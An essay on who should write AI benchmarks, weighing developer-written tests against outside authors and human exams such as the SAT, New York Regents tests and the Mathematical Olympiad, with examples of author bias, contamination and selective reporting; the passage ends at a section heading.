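# Should AI developers design the benchmarks their own systems are scored on?

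## Who writes the tests that AI systems are scored on

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems and to judge what a single system can do. Developers, the companies and research groups that build the systems, quote benchmark scores when they release a new one. Customers read the scores when they choose a product, and regulators have begun to write benchmarks into law. The people who decide what goes into a benchmark often work for a developer whose own system will be scored on it.

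### What a benchmark is made of

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether a model can do mathematics. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so she picks a task that draws on it, multiplying three-digit integers, and writes 1,000 items of the form "Calculate X * Y =". She also needs a metric, a rule that turns the model's outputs into a number, such as accuracy (the share of products it gets exactly right) or mean error (how far its answers are from the correct ones on average). Her benchmark has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability she set out to measure, which is mathematics and so much broader than multiplication.

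The test author is whoever decides what a benchmark covers and writes or selects its items. That person can affect the score at every step of the example, intentionally or not.

Whoever writes a test decides how much of it each subject takes up, and that can determine which system scores higher. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions assembled by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is 41% mathematics and 9% humanities and social sciences, according to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026). If one system answered 60% of the mathematics questions and 20% of the rest correctly, and a rival answered 30% of both, the first would win by about 36% to 30%. If mathematics made up only 10% of the test, the first would lose by 24% to 30%. Such choices can be innocent. The computer scientist Ernest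 Davis once wrote sample science problems for machines, though he did not offer them as a benchmark. He explained that many involved containers because he had been working on them, and none involved electric circuits because he finds circuits boring.

Authors who agree on coverage can still write very different items. Someone who knows how a system works will easily think of problems that its approach can solve. An author may also filter against a model, keeping only the items that a chosen AI model gets wrong, which makes the test hard for that model in particular. An item's reference answer may also be wrong. Baack and colleagues cite a July 2025 review by the research organisation FutureHouse, which estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, give or take 3.7 points, have answers that conflict with published evidence. A system scores higher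 on those items if it makes the same mistakes as the author.

The choice of metric alone can reverse a result. Suppose one model gets 900 of the 1,000 products exactly right and misses the rest by 50,000 on average, while another misses every product by one. The first model has higher accuracy (90% against 0%), but the second has a lower mean error (1 against 5,000).

Finally, developers choose which results to report, which gives them some influence even over tests they did not write. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) recount the case of Llama 4, a family of models that Meta released in 2025. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told an interviewer that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Developers also choose how to label a test. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, and its creators describe it as one, but Baack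 and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the release announcements quoting it presented it as a test of coding. Others labeled it a test of reasoning or, in one case, "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

### Conflict of interest, and three separate jobs

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, defined it as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one. For a test author, the primary interest is an accurate measurement. If the author also builds AI systems, the secondary interest is a high score and the sales, citations and prestige that follow. A person can meet this definition without doing anything wrong. Under the research policy of the UNM Health Sciences Center in New Mexico, for instance, a finding of conflict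 does not imply that the person acted unethically. A developer that writes its own benchmark therefore has a conflict of interest even if every test item is fair.

Different people can write a test, run it and choose which results to publish. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that separates writing the test from running it. Researchers and subject experts contribute the items, NIST runs the test, and developers submit their models without seeing the data, according to *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS, 2026). Items withheld from developers in this way form a held-out set. Computational linguists run a related kind of competition, called a shared task, in which organisers give all entrants the same data, test set and metric.

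A held-out set guards against contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a system's training data. A contaminated system may reproduce memorized answers instead of solving the problems. Keeping the items secret doesn't change what they cover, so items written by a developer can still suit its own methods. Even when an outsider writes a fair test, a developer can run it on ten versions of a model and announce only the best score. Proposals about who should write benchmarks therefore address only one of three jobs, since someone must also keep the items secret and someone must run the test and report the scores.

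### Two uses of a score, and what goes into it

Branford and Kraft borrow a list of four occasions on which people evaluate AI: during development, when selecting a model to use, before deployment, and in research on what models can do. For the question of authorship, these reduce to two kinds, those that require a ranking and those that require an absolute level. A buyer choosing between products needs a ranking, and an engineer comparing two versions of one model mostly needs one too. A regulator deciding whether a system is fit for release needs to know its level, regardless of its rivals' scores. The European Union's AI Act uses levels. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models the law classes as posing systemic risk.

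A test can be good for one of these purposes and bad for the other. A simple decomposition shows why:

score = ability on the target + author bias + mismatch + noise

Ability on the target is what the system would score on an ideal test of that target. Author bias is the part of a score difference that exists because the items suit the test author's own system or method; the formula adds it as points to the favoured system's score. Mismatch is the number of points a system gains or loses because the test does not fit that kind of system, whoever built it. The Open Encyclopedia's entry describes models that pass a test through statistical shortcuts, without the ability it was meant to detect, and models that have the ability but fail because of some incidental demand of the task. Noise is luck in which items were on the test and in how the system answered that day.

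Subtracting one system's score from another's turns each term into a difference and cancels whatever the two systems share. Suppose two language models of similar design have equal ability, worth 60 points, and the developer of Model 1 wrote the test.

| | Model 1 (test author's own) | Model 2 (a rival's) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability on the target | 60 | 60 |
| Author bias | +4 | 0 |
| Mismatch | +15 | +15 |
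| Score, leaving out noise | 79 | 75 |

In this invented case, mismatch adds 15 points to each model's score, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Author bias adds 4 points to Model 1's score alone, which produces the whole of its false lead. Mismatch matters more to anyone who wants to know how well each model performs, because it accounts for all 15 excess points in Model 2's score and 15 of the 19 in Model 1's. Even a convincing argument that mismatch is the larger error would therefore not settle who should write the tests that rank competing products.

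Whether these errors cancel out depends on how alike the test-takers are. Mismatch still affects the comparison when the two systems are of different kinds, such as a language model and a program built on hand-written rules, or when one of the test-takers is a person. Author bias cancels out when both systems belong to outsiders and the items suit them equally, or when both use the method that the items favour. A test written by one maker of language models might therefore rank two other companies' language models quite fairly.

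If two scores each have an independent standard error of 2 points, the gap between them has a standard error of about 2.8, so comparing scores does not generally cancel their noise. Some of the luck in the choice of questions does cancel, because both systems answered the same ones. How much noise remains also depends on which kind of accuracy the claim is about. NIST's *New Report* (2026) introduces a statistical method that separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider pool of similar questions. NIST applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the second comparison has to account for chance in which questions were selected. Asking each question several times reduces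 the noise from inconsistent answers, but it cannot show how the models would have scored on a different set of questions.

In the same work, NIST found that the difficulty ratings question writers assigned to items in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models. NIST says that people and models may differ in what they find hard, or that the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people.

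The formula is a simplification. Scores stop at 100%, so they can hide an advantage near the top of the scale. Contamination fits none of the four terms neatly, since it helps whichever system trained on the items, regardless of who wrote them. Separating a score into its terms requires a comparison, for example with a second test of the same ability by a different author. It also requires agreement on what the ability is, which is often missing. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models in which more than half rested on a contested definition of what they were supposed to measure, or on no definition. Without a definition, the first term of the sum has no clear meaning, and the author's choice of items ends up determining what it means.

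### Who writes benchmarks now

Baack and colleagues made the best recent count of who writes benchmarks. They went through the announcements of the 139 models released in 2025 by 11 prominent developers, seven from the United States and Europe and four from China. They counted a benchmark as highlighted if the announcement named it and gave a score in a main table or figure. Of the 139 releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they highlighted 231 different ones. The researchers left out model cards, the more technical documents that accompany a release, because they wanted to see what developers tell the general public.

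Of the people who wrote these benchmarks, 43.9% gave an affiliation in industry, 39.0% in academia and 0.4% in government. The industry share rises to 64.5% for benchmarks published in 2025 and highlighted by Western developers. (That is how the paper describes the group. The documentation of the accompanying data defines it as authors from the West, which is not quite the same thing.)

These percentages count authors, so a paper with fifty names counts ten times as much as a paper with five. They also leave out tests that have no paper, including the most popular benchmark, AIME 2025, which was quoted in 46.8% of the announcements. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics contest and a human-oriented test, meaning an exam or contest written to compare people. "Industry" includes companies other than the 11 developers being tested, such as Scale AI, which helped to make Humanity's Last Exam.

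We therefore cannot tell from affiliations how often developers used their own benchmarks. Baack and colleagues partly answer this question. They found that 36 of the 231 benchmarks, about 16%, were wholly or partly created by a developer that then used them on one of its own models. OpenAI alone highlighted ten that it had made. Of these 36 benchmarks, 19 (52.8%) dated from 2025. About 65 of the 231 benchmarks appeared that year, so roughly 29% of the new ones were in this group, compared with 10% of the rest.

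Baack and colleagues read this as a rising trend. It may be one, but a single year of announcements is weak evidence for it. A developer's new benchmark will probably appear first in its own announcements, before others have had time to adopt it, and benchmarks that developers made in earlier years and then stopped using would not appear in the sample.

The count of 36 benchmarks does not show how often developers quote their own tests, which could be once or in every release. The researchers' open dataset, *benchmarking cultures 25*, could be used to work this out. One table pairs each model with the benchmarks highlighted for it, another names the organisation behind each model, and a third gives the affiliations of each benchmark's authors. Joining them would show in how many cases a developer reported a score on its own test, at least for benchmarks with listed authors. None of the ready-made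 summary tables described on the dataset's page contains that figure. Individual cases are easy to spot. For example, the recorded source for the GraphWalks benchmark is OpenAI's announcement of its model GPT-4.1.

Developers seem to select existing benchmarks more often than they design their own. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one of the 11 developers. At most 36 of those can be the developer's own, so in at least 110 cases a developer chose someone else's test that none of the other ten highlighted. Eriksson and colleagues define a benchmark partly as something a research community typically chooses as a shared framework for comparing models. Most of the benchmarks in these announcements did not serve that purpose in 2025, because readers could not use them to rank two developers' models, however fair the items were.

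There are three views on who should write the tests. Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking is Broken* that AI developers should not judge their own systems and that outsiders should write the tests. Others would use exams and contests made for people, which already exist in large numbers and whose writers had no AI system to favour. The third view leaves the work to developers and their research community. Davis (2018) defends it by arguing that tests made for people would distort the results more, in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, a position paper that first appeared in 2014.

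## The case for giving the tests to outside authors

The case for outside authors holds even if no developer cheats. A developer gains from a high score because, as Branford and Kraft observe, benchmarks are an important lever for marketing. It also knows its own system's strengths after months or years of working on them. A benchmark holds a few hundred or a few thousand of the practically unlimited questions someone could ask about a subject like mathematics, so whoever writes it has to choose. The problems that come to mind most easily are often the ones that person has been working on. Readers see only the finished test, so they can't see which questions were never written.

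Even a mild bias in which problems a developer thinks of can give her system a large lead. Suppose systems A and B can each solve half of the problems in a field, and that whether A solves a problem has no bearing on whether B does. A's developer writes a test without trying to favour A, but she is one and a half times as likely to think of a problem that A can solve as one that it can't. A will then score about 60% and B about 50%. Cheng and colleagues give the extreme case in *Benchmarking is Broken*. If the test contains only tasks that A solves and B fails, A will score 100% and B will score zero, although the two are equally able.

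Outside authors, like developers, leave out most of the possible questions. The argument for using them is that their omissions are less likely to match one competitor's weaknesses.

The physicist Nick McGreivy came across a case of selective testing as a doctoral student at Princeton, when he tried to use a physics-informed neural network, an AI method for solving the equations that describe fluids and plasmas. The paper that introduced the method had demonstrated it on a series of classic problems. In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy writes that he replaced one of these with a different but still extremely simple equation, and the output looked nothing like the exact solution. Extensive tuning fixed that, but no amount of tuning gave a decent solution to slightly harder equations. He writes that the method's inventors had also seen settings work on one equation and fail on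 another, but showed no examples of failure. McGreivy thinks most scientists aren't trying to mislead anyone but have strong incentives to present favourable results.

### Earlier statements of the worry

AI researchers were discussing biased benchmarks by June 1990, when NASA's Ames Research Center held a one-day workshop on testing intelligent agents (programs that sense their surroundings and act on them). *Collected Notes from The Benchmarks and Metrics Workshop* (Drummond, Kaelbling and Rosenschein, 1991) reproduces the participants' papers and slides. One participant, Paul Rosenbloom, wrote that it was difficult and perhaps impossible to build a set of benchmarks that didn't favour some capabilities, or even one variety of a capability, such as one kind of machine learning. If the bias couldn't be removed, he wanted researchers to discuss up front what the benchmarks favoured.

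Many of the people proposing tasks at the workshop were also building agents. Martha Pollack presented Tileworld, a simulated grid on which a robot has to fill holes with tiles. One of its stated purposes was to study an agent design she had helped to invent. In 1993, Pollack, Steve Hanks and Paul Cohen published an article on the benefits and dangers of such tests. According to the summary in *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning* (Howe and Dahlman, 2002), benchmarks give researchers a common metric and control over their experiments, but the results may not generalise, and researchers may build their next systems to excel on the benchmark whether or not it resembles any real application. Hanks wrote in the article that planning by the agents in two Tileworld experiments was feasible "only because the testbed is so simple" (quoted in Cohen, 1995, *Ecological Validity*).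 An agent had at most four actions to choose from and complete, perfect and free information about its world.

Hanks, Pollack and Cohen were mostly concerned with how a benchmark affects the systems people build afterwards. Author bias is the reverse effect, in which an existing system shapes the test. Howe and Dahlman, who studied planners (programs that work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal), considered both effects. They expected a planner to do better on the problems its developers had built it for, and thought even a general-purpose planner might be subtly biased by the problems its developers had tested it on. Under the heading *Problem Assumption 1*, they report that all but one of the planners did better on such problems. Weicker makes a similar point about computer hardware, where a benchmark program may have a built-in bias towards the machine it was first written for.

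These researchers asked for modest remedies. Rosenbloom wanted disclosure, and Howe and Dahlman wanted their community to put more work into its benchmark problems.

### A supervised exam for AI systems

Some of the failures Cheng and colleagues list concern who writes the benchmark. A benchmark's creators may collude with a model's creators to put together a set of tests that suits the model, though the paper presents this only as a risk and gives no case of it. Designers under pressure to produce impressive results may also pick examples that favour one type of system, intentionally or not.

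Their example of biased test data is more concrete. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam chose five models and kept only questions that all five got wrong, which penalises those five and gives any new model an artificial advantage. It's a fair criticism, but neither organiser was a developer with a model being scored. Outside authors can therefore favour or penalise particular systems just by how they filter questions.

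Most of the other failures on the list have little to do with who writes the items. Developers selectively report favorable results, and teams can submit as many entries as they like. Models also train on test items. Cheng and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, could supply hidden answer options from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, in 57% of cases. Changing who writes the items would fix none of these problems, so Cheng and colleagues propose changing how the whole test is run.

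Cheng and colleagues want AI benchmarks to be run like the SAT, the GRE and bar exams, which have supervisors, identity checks, appeals and regularly changing questions. They ask why machines should face lower standards than people. Under their rules, the questions would stay secret until the test began, and every system would answer them in the same sealed environment. A share of the questions would be retired each round. Any team could enter a system for the cost of the computing.

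PeerBench, their prototype, works roughly as follows:

1. A contributor writes a test and a program to score it, and registers a cryptographic fingerprint of both, so that any later change would show.
2. The models registered at that point answer the items. The contributor computes their scores and keeps the logs.
3. At least three randomly assigned reviewers rate the test's quality from −1 to 2, and reviewers rerun the scoring to check it.
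4. The platform gives the test a weight. A model's overall score is the weighted average of its scores on all the tests.
5. The platform eventually retires the test and publishes it, along with the models' answers and the reviews.

A test's weight is 0.7 times its quality rating plus 0.3 times its contributor's reputation score, which is capped at 2. The weight cannot fall below zero. A test with the top rating from a contributor with no reputation would weigh 1.4. A test rated 0 from a contributor with the highest reputation would weigh 0.6, so reputation alone can keep a mediocre test in the count. If reviewers rated that contributor's test −1, its weight would be zero.

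Nothing in this workflow stops a developer's employees from registering as contributors, so PeerBench relies on catching them. If one contributor's tests favour a model and everyone else's don't, the discrepancy should be visible, and the contributor could lose reputation and a deposit. That could work against a single biased contributor, but it would not reveal a bias that most contributors share. The reviewing rules might even protect a shared bias, because a reviewer's own reputation depends on how closely their ratings follow the consensus.

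The prototype also falls short of its designers' own standard of fairness. They say scoring is fairest when authors finish a test before a model comes out and all models take it at the same time. Otherwise a contributor can choose items to help or handicap a model that already exists. Because developers want quick feedback, the prototype mainly scores models on request and relies on the reputation system to limit such manipulation. Cheng and colleagues intend the scheme as a certificate to use alongside open benchmarks, and suggest that a neutral body such as NIST could host it.

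### Drugs, accounts and cars

The best-known comparison is with drug approval. McGreivy told *Nature* in August 2025 that most people who use AI for science seem content to let developers judge their tools by criteria of their own choosing. "That's like letting pharmaceutical companies decide whether their drug should go to market," he said. *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) quotes the comparison. In his essay, McGreivy attributes the exaggerated results in his field mainly to a conflict of interest, because researchers stand to gain from the verdicts they reach on AI models.

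McGreivy and his adviser reviewed 76 papers that claimed an AI method had beaten a standard numerical method on equations from fluid mechanics. In 60 of them (79%), the comparison was unfair because the researchers had picked a weak competitor or had not compared the two on an equal footing. This is good evidence that researchers with a stake in the result make choices that flatter their own methods. But the review covers choices about what to compare a method with, and doesn't measure how much the selection of test problems distorted the results.

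*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) repeats the drug comparison and adds that companies cannot audit their own financial statements. In both cases, outsiders do only part of the work. Drug companies usually run their own trials, and a regulator decides whether the results justify selling the drug. Companies write their own accounts, and auditors check them against common standards. Both comparisons support outside rules and an outside verdict more than they support requiring outsiders to write every test item.

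Car safety is a closer match. Euro NCAP, an independent European programme, sets its own crash tests and has rated new cars since 1997. One proposal would treat the scores in AI release announcements similarly. A developer would hand over a nearly finished model at least a week before launch, and an outside body would run the tests under standard conditions and commit in advance to publishing the results. Specialised bodies would also write new tests in fields such as coding and biosecurity. The case for having outsiders run the tests is already fairly strong. Third parties often get substantially lower scores than developers report, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), and developers often use non-standard prompting. Neither finding shows whether the test items were slanted.

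### Would publishing the items be enough?

A developer could reply that it publishes its benchmark and that its rivals have a strong reason to look for faults. Rivals can find some faults this way, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions and errors in the scoring program. If the developer also publishes scores by subject, a reader who thinks the test contains too much mathematics can recalculate the total with less weight on it.

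Those who favour outside authors answer that publishing a test doesn't correct for how its questions were chosen. In the example of systems A and B, B's developer could read the whole test and find nothing wrong with any question. To show that the selection favours A, B's developer would need questions sampled from the field by an outsider. If B's developer publishes its own test instead, readers have two tests, each of which may favour its author's system.

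The history of planning research supports giving the tests to outside authors. Researchers had large public collections of benchmark problems, but each paper reported results on only some of them, and Howe and Dahlman concluded that this choice could well affect the outcome of any comparison. Rivals can also be slow to check results. McGreivy says four years passed before anyone published a paper on the failures of physics-informed neural networks, although he suspects that many scientists had run into them. He had presented his own failed experiments only as a poster at an obscure conference.

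Publishing test items also lets developers train on them, so Cheng and colleagues would release items only after they are retired. They recognise that readers might then suspect a secret test of favouring some method, so they suggest an examining board, with rotating members from several institutions, that would publish statistics on each test's topics and difficulty. Those statistics would show whether a test had too much mathematics, but probably not whether the mathematics problems were of a kind that is easy for one system.

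### What the view depends on

The case for outside authors depends on author bias being large, but the argument from easy choices shows only which direction the bias runs, so its size has to be measured. The ten-point lead in the example came from assuming that the developer was 1.5 times as likely to think of problems her system could solve. At 1.05 times, the lead would be about one point, too small to notice on a test of 100 items, where chance alone gives each score a standard error of about five points.

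Outsiders also need expertise. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* warns that regulators rarely have enough of it to design criteria for specialised subjects, though its own method is meant to fill that gap by drawing on independent professionals. Access is another obstacle. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that developers decide who may examine their models and how, and that people who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. How much access matters depends on the test. A mathematician can write a hard problem without access to the model, but someone designing a test of whether a model hides its abilities probably needs to study the model closely.

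Finally, outsiders have to stay independent of the companies they test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes independent evaluation as relying on the goodwill of a small group of companies, which exposes it to capture by the industry. Funding can create the same dependence. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Making evaluators more competent can also make them less independent. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with privileges like those of employees. These evaluators will know far more about the models than outsiders without such access, but they will depend on the companies for it.

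## The case for using tests written for people

Exam boards avoid the dependence on AI developers that outside evaluators risk, because they write their questions for students and need neither access to a model nor money from its maker. They also have no system of their own to favour, so using their exams ought to eliminate author bias, at least in the questions themselves. Mismatch is still possible, since a test that suits people may suit machines badly.

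In the 2000s, researchers who used tests written for people mostly wanted a hard test that outsiders would recognise and a score they could compare with a person's. Neutrality does not seem to have been the main attraction at first.

### Chemistry and the SAT

In an early attempt sponsored by Vulcan, the company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, three teams built systems to answer questions like those on the Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry exam, which American high-school students can take for university credit. *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* (Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2004) describes the entry that came first. After four months, the team handed its system to Vulcan, which put it behind a firewall before releasing the exam. The team could no longer change the system but had two weeks to translate the questions into its formal language, and a panel of experts checked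 the translations. Three graders, working independently, gave the answers an average of 49%, which Barker and colleagues equate with a 3 on the AP scale of 1 to 5. The other two systems scored 44% and 37%.

These safeguards would answer many complaints about developers' own tests, but they came from Vulcan, not the exam. Copyright kept Vulcan from using real AP questions, so it set new ones in a similar style. It also limited the exam to about 70 pages of a textbook, on topics that require deep reasoning but not spatial reasoning or handling uncertainty. All three systems reasoned formally over encoded knowledge, so the limits probably didn't favour one over another. The limits matter more when comparing the systems with students, who have to read the questions in English and study the whole syllabus.

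MITRE's *Selected Grand Challenges in Cognitive Science* (2005) proposed to DARPA, the US military's research agency, a contest in which a computer would take the SAT, the American university entrance test. It would take the same version as that year's students and have 3 hours and 45 minutes to finish. The system would run on one laptop without an internet connection, and its makers would have to leave the room. The College Board, which runs the SAT, would mark the answers, so the developer would neither write the test nor mark it. A system that reached the 50th percentile of students would win a suggested $1 million.

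MITRE liked the SAT because it came with scoring rules and students' scores, and because parents would want to know the result ("would a computer score as well as my child?"). But MITRE also pointed out that people dispute how well the SAT predicts a student's success, and that nobody had any data on what it would predict about a machine.

### School science

Clark, Harrison and Balasubramanian (2013), in *A study of the knowledge base requirements*, picked an easier target, a science test for fourth-graders (aged nine or ten). They used it to plan research as much as to measure progress, working out what kinds of knowledge a program would need to pass. The test was one of New York State's Regents exams, and the state publishes past papers, whereas researchers could see real SAT papers only under strict non-disclosure agreements. Davis thought no AI researcher should accept such terms, because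 nobody could then discuss how a program had handled a particular question.

Clark and Etzioni make the fullest case for school exams in *My Computer Is an Honor Student* (2016). Both worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, and they wanted machines to take exams exactly as written, so that nobody could reword a question to suit a program. They also valued the range of difficulty. A program that looks up facts can work out which of four objects conducts electricity best (an iron nail). It does worse when asked which surface is best for a roller-skate race. The answer is blacktop, but "sand" often appears near "surface" and "grass" near "race", which can mislead the program. They argued that a program is unlikely to get through a whole exam this varied on one trick.

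Clark and Etzioni also wrote that researchers who invent commonsense questions for machines run "a significant risk of biasing the set toward one's own preconceived notions" of common sense. They noted that critics had sometimes said this of the Winograd schema challenge, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns for a machine to resolve. Davis, one of the challenge's designers, had objected that school exams leave out what everyone knows. Clark and Etzioni replied that many exam questions require such knowledge indirectly.

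Exam boards also have preconceptions about what pupils should learn, and these could accidentally favour one AI system over another. But a board can't slant its questions towards its own system if it doesn't have one.

Exam boards also check their questions, though not perfectly. Davis found one in the 2014 fourth-grade test that listed the noon temperatures on four Wednesdays in March (42, 45, 48 and 51) and expected pupils to predict 54 for the fifth. He said the one serious advantage of standardized tests is that the public easily understands them. People will accept that a program has passed the SAT, but they will be suspicious of a test that its developer made up.

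Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, used this familiarity to challenge IBM, a competitor that had been announcing that its Watson system was going to college and would soon diagnose patients. KNKX's *Can your software ace an 8th grade science test?* (2015) quotes him as wanting Watson to "ace the 8th grade science test" first.

### What came of the Regents project

In October 2015 the institute opened an eighth-grade science competition to anyone, and more than 700 teams entered. By the end of January scores had risen from 32.5% to 58.8%, according to Clark and Etzioni.

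The final version of the institute's own system, Aristo, had eight programs, called solvers, that worked separately on the multiple-choice questions, and another component that merged their answers. Some solvers searched a large collection of text for a sentence that matched the question and one of the answer options, or measured how strongly the words in the question were associated with those in the option. Others linked facts into a chain, or worked out how a change in one quantity would affect another. The most successful used language models. Aristo's developers trained these on exam questions and gave them relevant sentences from the text collection along with each new question.

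The developers reported the following scores on eighth-grade Regents questions that they had kept out of training. Guessing would earn about 25%.

| Year | Aristo's score |
| --- | --- |
| 2014 | 36.4% |
| 2015 | 58.1% |
| 2016 | 63.1% |
| 2017 | 72.2% |
| 2018 | 73.1% |
| 2019 | 91.6% |

The test set had 119 questions, so the last score means Aristo got 109 right. Language models account for most of the jump in 2019. Because New York kept issuing new exams, the developers could also check whether they had tuned the system too closely to old ones. Aristo averaged 93.3% on the eighth-grade exams from 2017 to 2019, which didn't exist when the project began.

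An eighth-grade science exam no longer separates the leading models, but these results are still good evidence that an exam written for people can measure progress its writers never had in mind. Google and Facebook did not build BERT and RoBERTa, the language models behind the jump, to pass science exams in New York.

The idea became looser as it spread through computational linguistics. *Standardized Tests as benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence*, by Sachan, Seo and colleagues, includes question sets that researchers had produced specially for machines. One is MCTest, a set of stories with questions, which Clark and Etzioni had named as an example of the synthetic tests they wanted to avoid. Calling such a set a standardized test doesn't make the researchers who produced it neutral.

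### New problems every year

Old Regents papers are poor test material because today's language models learn from much of the public web and may already have seen them. The modern argument therefore relies on contests that set new problems every year. A model that finished training before a contest cannot have memorised its problems.

The benchmark *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 language models on 162 problems written for people, taken from seven of that year's mathematics competitions. It confirmed that contamination had affected earlier benchmarks.

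Developers also quote scores on these contests. In the count by Baack and colleagues, AIME 2025 was the benchmark quoted most often, AIME 2024 came fifth, and HMMT 2025, another student mathematics contest, came 15th. The AIME 2024 problems had been public for about a year or longer when the announcements in the count appeared. A contest is free of contamination only for models that finished training before it took place, and developers evidently keep quoting it afterwards.

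The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is harder and gets more attention. It has six problems worth seven points each. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of the 42 points in 2025, enough for a gold medal. In July 2026 a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote became the first AI to score all 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

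InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) describes the conditions. Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit their answers by a deadline. RedNote said that the rules forbade human help and that its answers went to the IMO's organisers for grading. Huawei also reported a perfect score. So did seven of the 666 students. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four more systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported 42 points for each. (Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.)

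The Olympiad's organisers wrote the problems, kept them secret and graded RedNote's answers, which is close to what MITRE had proposed for the SAT. Newspapers could also report the result without explaining the test. In 2026, the Brazilian daily Estado de Minas ran a wire story headlined *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* ("AI catches up with humans and gets a perfect score in the International Mathematical Olympiad"). Davis had called this kind of publicity a double-edged sword, because people may conclude that a program is as intelligent as a person who passes the same test.

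The contest also can't rank the six systems that tied at 42 points in 2026. Its organisers have little reason to write harder problems to separate machines, because they are writing for contestants under 20.

### Choosing which exams to report

Even if developers don't write the exams, they choose which results to report. Suppose a system can solve 70% of problems at a certain level, and its developer tries it on ten equally hard contests of 30 problems each. Each score will typically vary by about eight points depending on which problems appear, so the best of the ten will typically be around 83%. If the developer reports only that score, it will overstate the system's ability by about 13 points.

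Developers can also choose which of an exam's questions to use. Aristo's developers never reworded a question, but they left out those that had diagrams or required a written answer. They did so because their research was about language and reasoning, and they disclosed what they had omitted. But only about a quarter of the eighth-grade questions remained. If Aristo had left the others blank, its 91.6% score would have been about 23% on the full exam. The requirement to take exams exactly as written doesn't prevent this unless developers must also include every question.

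Choosing a benchmark for the whole field raises a similar problem. MIT Technology Review (2015) reported that Etzioni was trying to persuade other researchers to measure progress with standardized school tests while his institute was preparing Aristo for one. By the usual definition he had a conflict of interest, even though nobody at the institute had written the exam.

Supporters of human exams can reply that selective reporting is easier to detect than slanted questions, because readers can look up a year's contests and see whether a developer left one out. An outsider can then run the missing contest, much as *MathArena* ran contests on dozens of models, though with computing from the cloud division of Google, itself a developer. Developers could also name the contests they will report before they see any scores, then report each one in full.

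This is a good reply for mathematics, where contests are frequent and many answers are easy to check. Baack and colleagues observe that tests of mathematics and coding can draw on existing resources like annual competitions, whereas tests of general knowledge are more ambiguous. They class ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks as at least partly tests of mathematics. A developer could report its model's scores on every mathematics contest of the year and still tell a hospital or a law firm little about whether to buy the model. In many other fields, the choice is between old exams, whose answers may be in the training data, and new tests that somebody has to write for the purpose.

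## The case for letting developers and their research community write the tests

Davis would have AI researchers, including those who build the programs, write new tests. In his position paper, he considers four possible advantages of standardized exams and finds most of them minor or illusory.

One argument against writing new tests is that many exams already exist. Davis calls this the "argument from laziness" and takes it fairly seriously, because good tests take a lot of work to write. But he thinks any field that cares about evaluation eventually has to do that work, as computational linguists did.

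Exam boards also vet their questions and know in detail how people perform on them. Davis found enough faulty questions to doubt the vetting, and he saw little use for the data on people. A program may calculate better than any human but fail on something a small child knows. Researchers therefore learn little about a program from knowing that 12-year-olds can usually answer a question and five-year-olds can't.

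Davis took the public's trust in exams more seriously, but he had seen it lead to exaggerated claims. In 2013 researchers gave an IQ test for young children to a system based on ConceptNet, a collection of everyday facts, and claimed the "Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old" in the title of their paper. *Computerworld* then reported that the top AI system was as smart as a four-year-old. Unlike a four-year-old, ConceptNet could not make up a story or chat.

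The remaining advantage is neutrality. As Davis puts the argument, letting developers also design the benchmarks means "putting the foxes in charge of the chicken coops", because they will write problems that fit their own ideas of how to solve them. He calls this a legitimate concern but expects "much less distortion" from it than from applying tests made for people to AI.

That reply is a prediction about the sizes of two errors, and Davis measures neither. His close study of exam questions shows that they leave out much of what a machine would need to know, but he doesn't estimate how much this distorts a score. He has no data on tests that researchers wrote to suit their own programs.

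In the same paper, Davis also predicted that statistics over surface features could not solve the problems in standardized science tests, and that solving them would almost certainly take major advances in knowledge representation, reasoning and the interpretation of diagrams. Five years later, Aristo succeeded on questions without diagrams, mostly because of language models. People still argue about whether such models rely on surface statistics, but the progress did not come from the advances he expected. His forecast about distortion may be better, but it also rests on an expert's intuition about what a test will measure.

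### What researchers can ask and examiners can't

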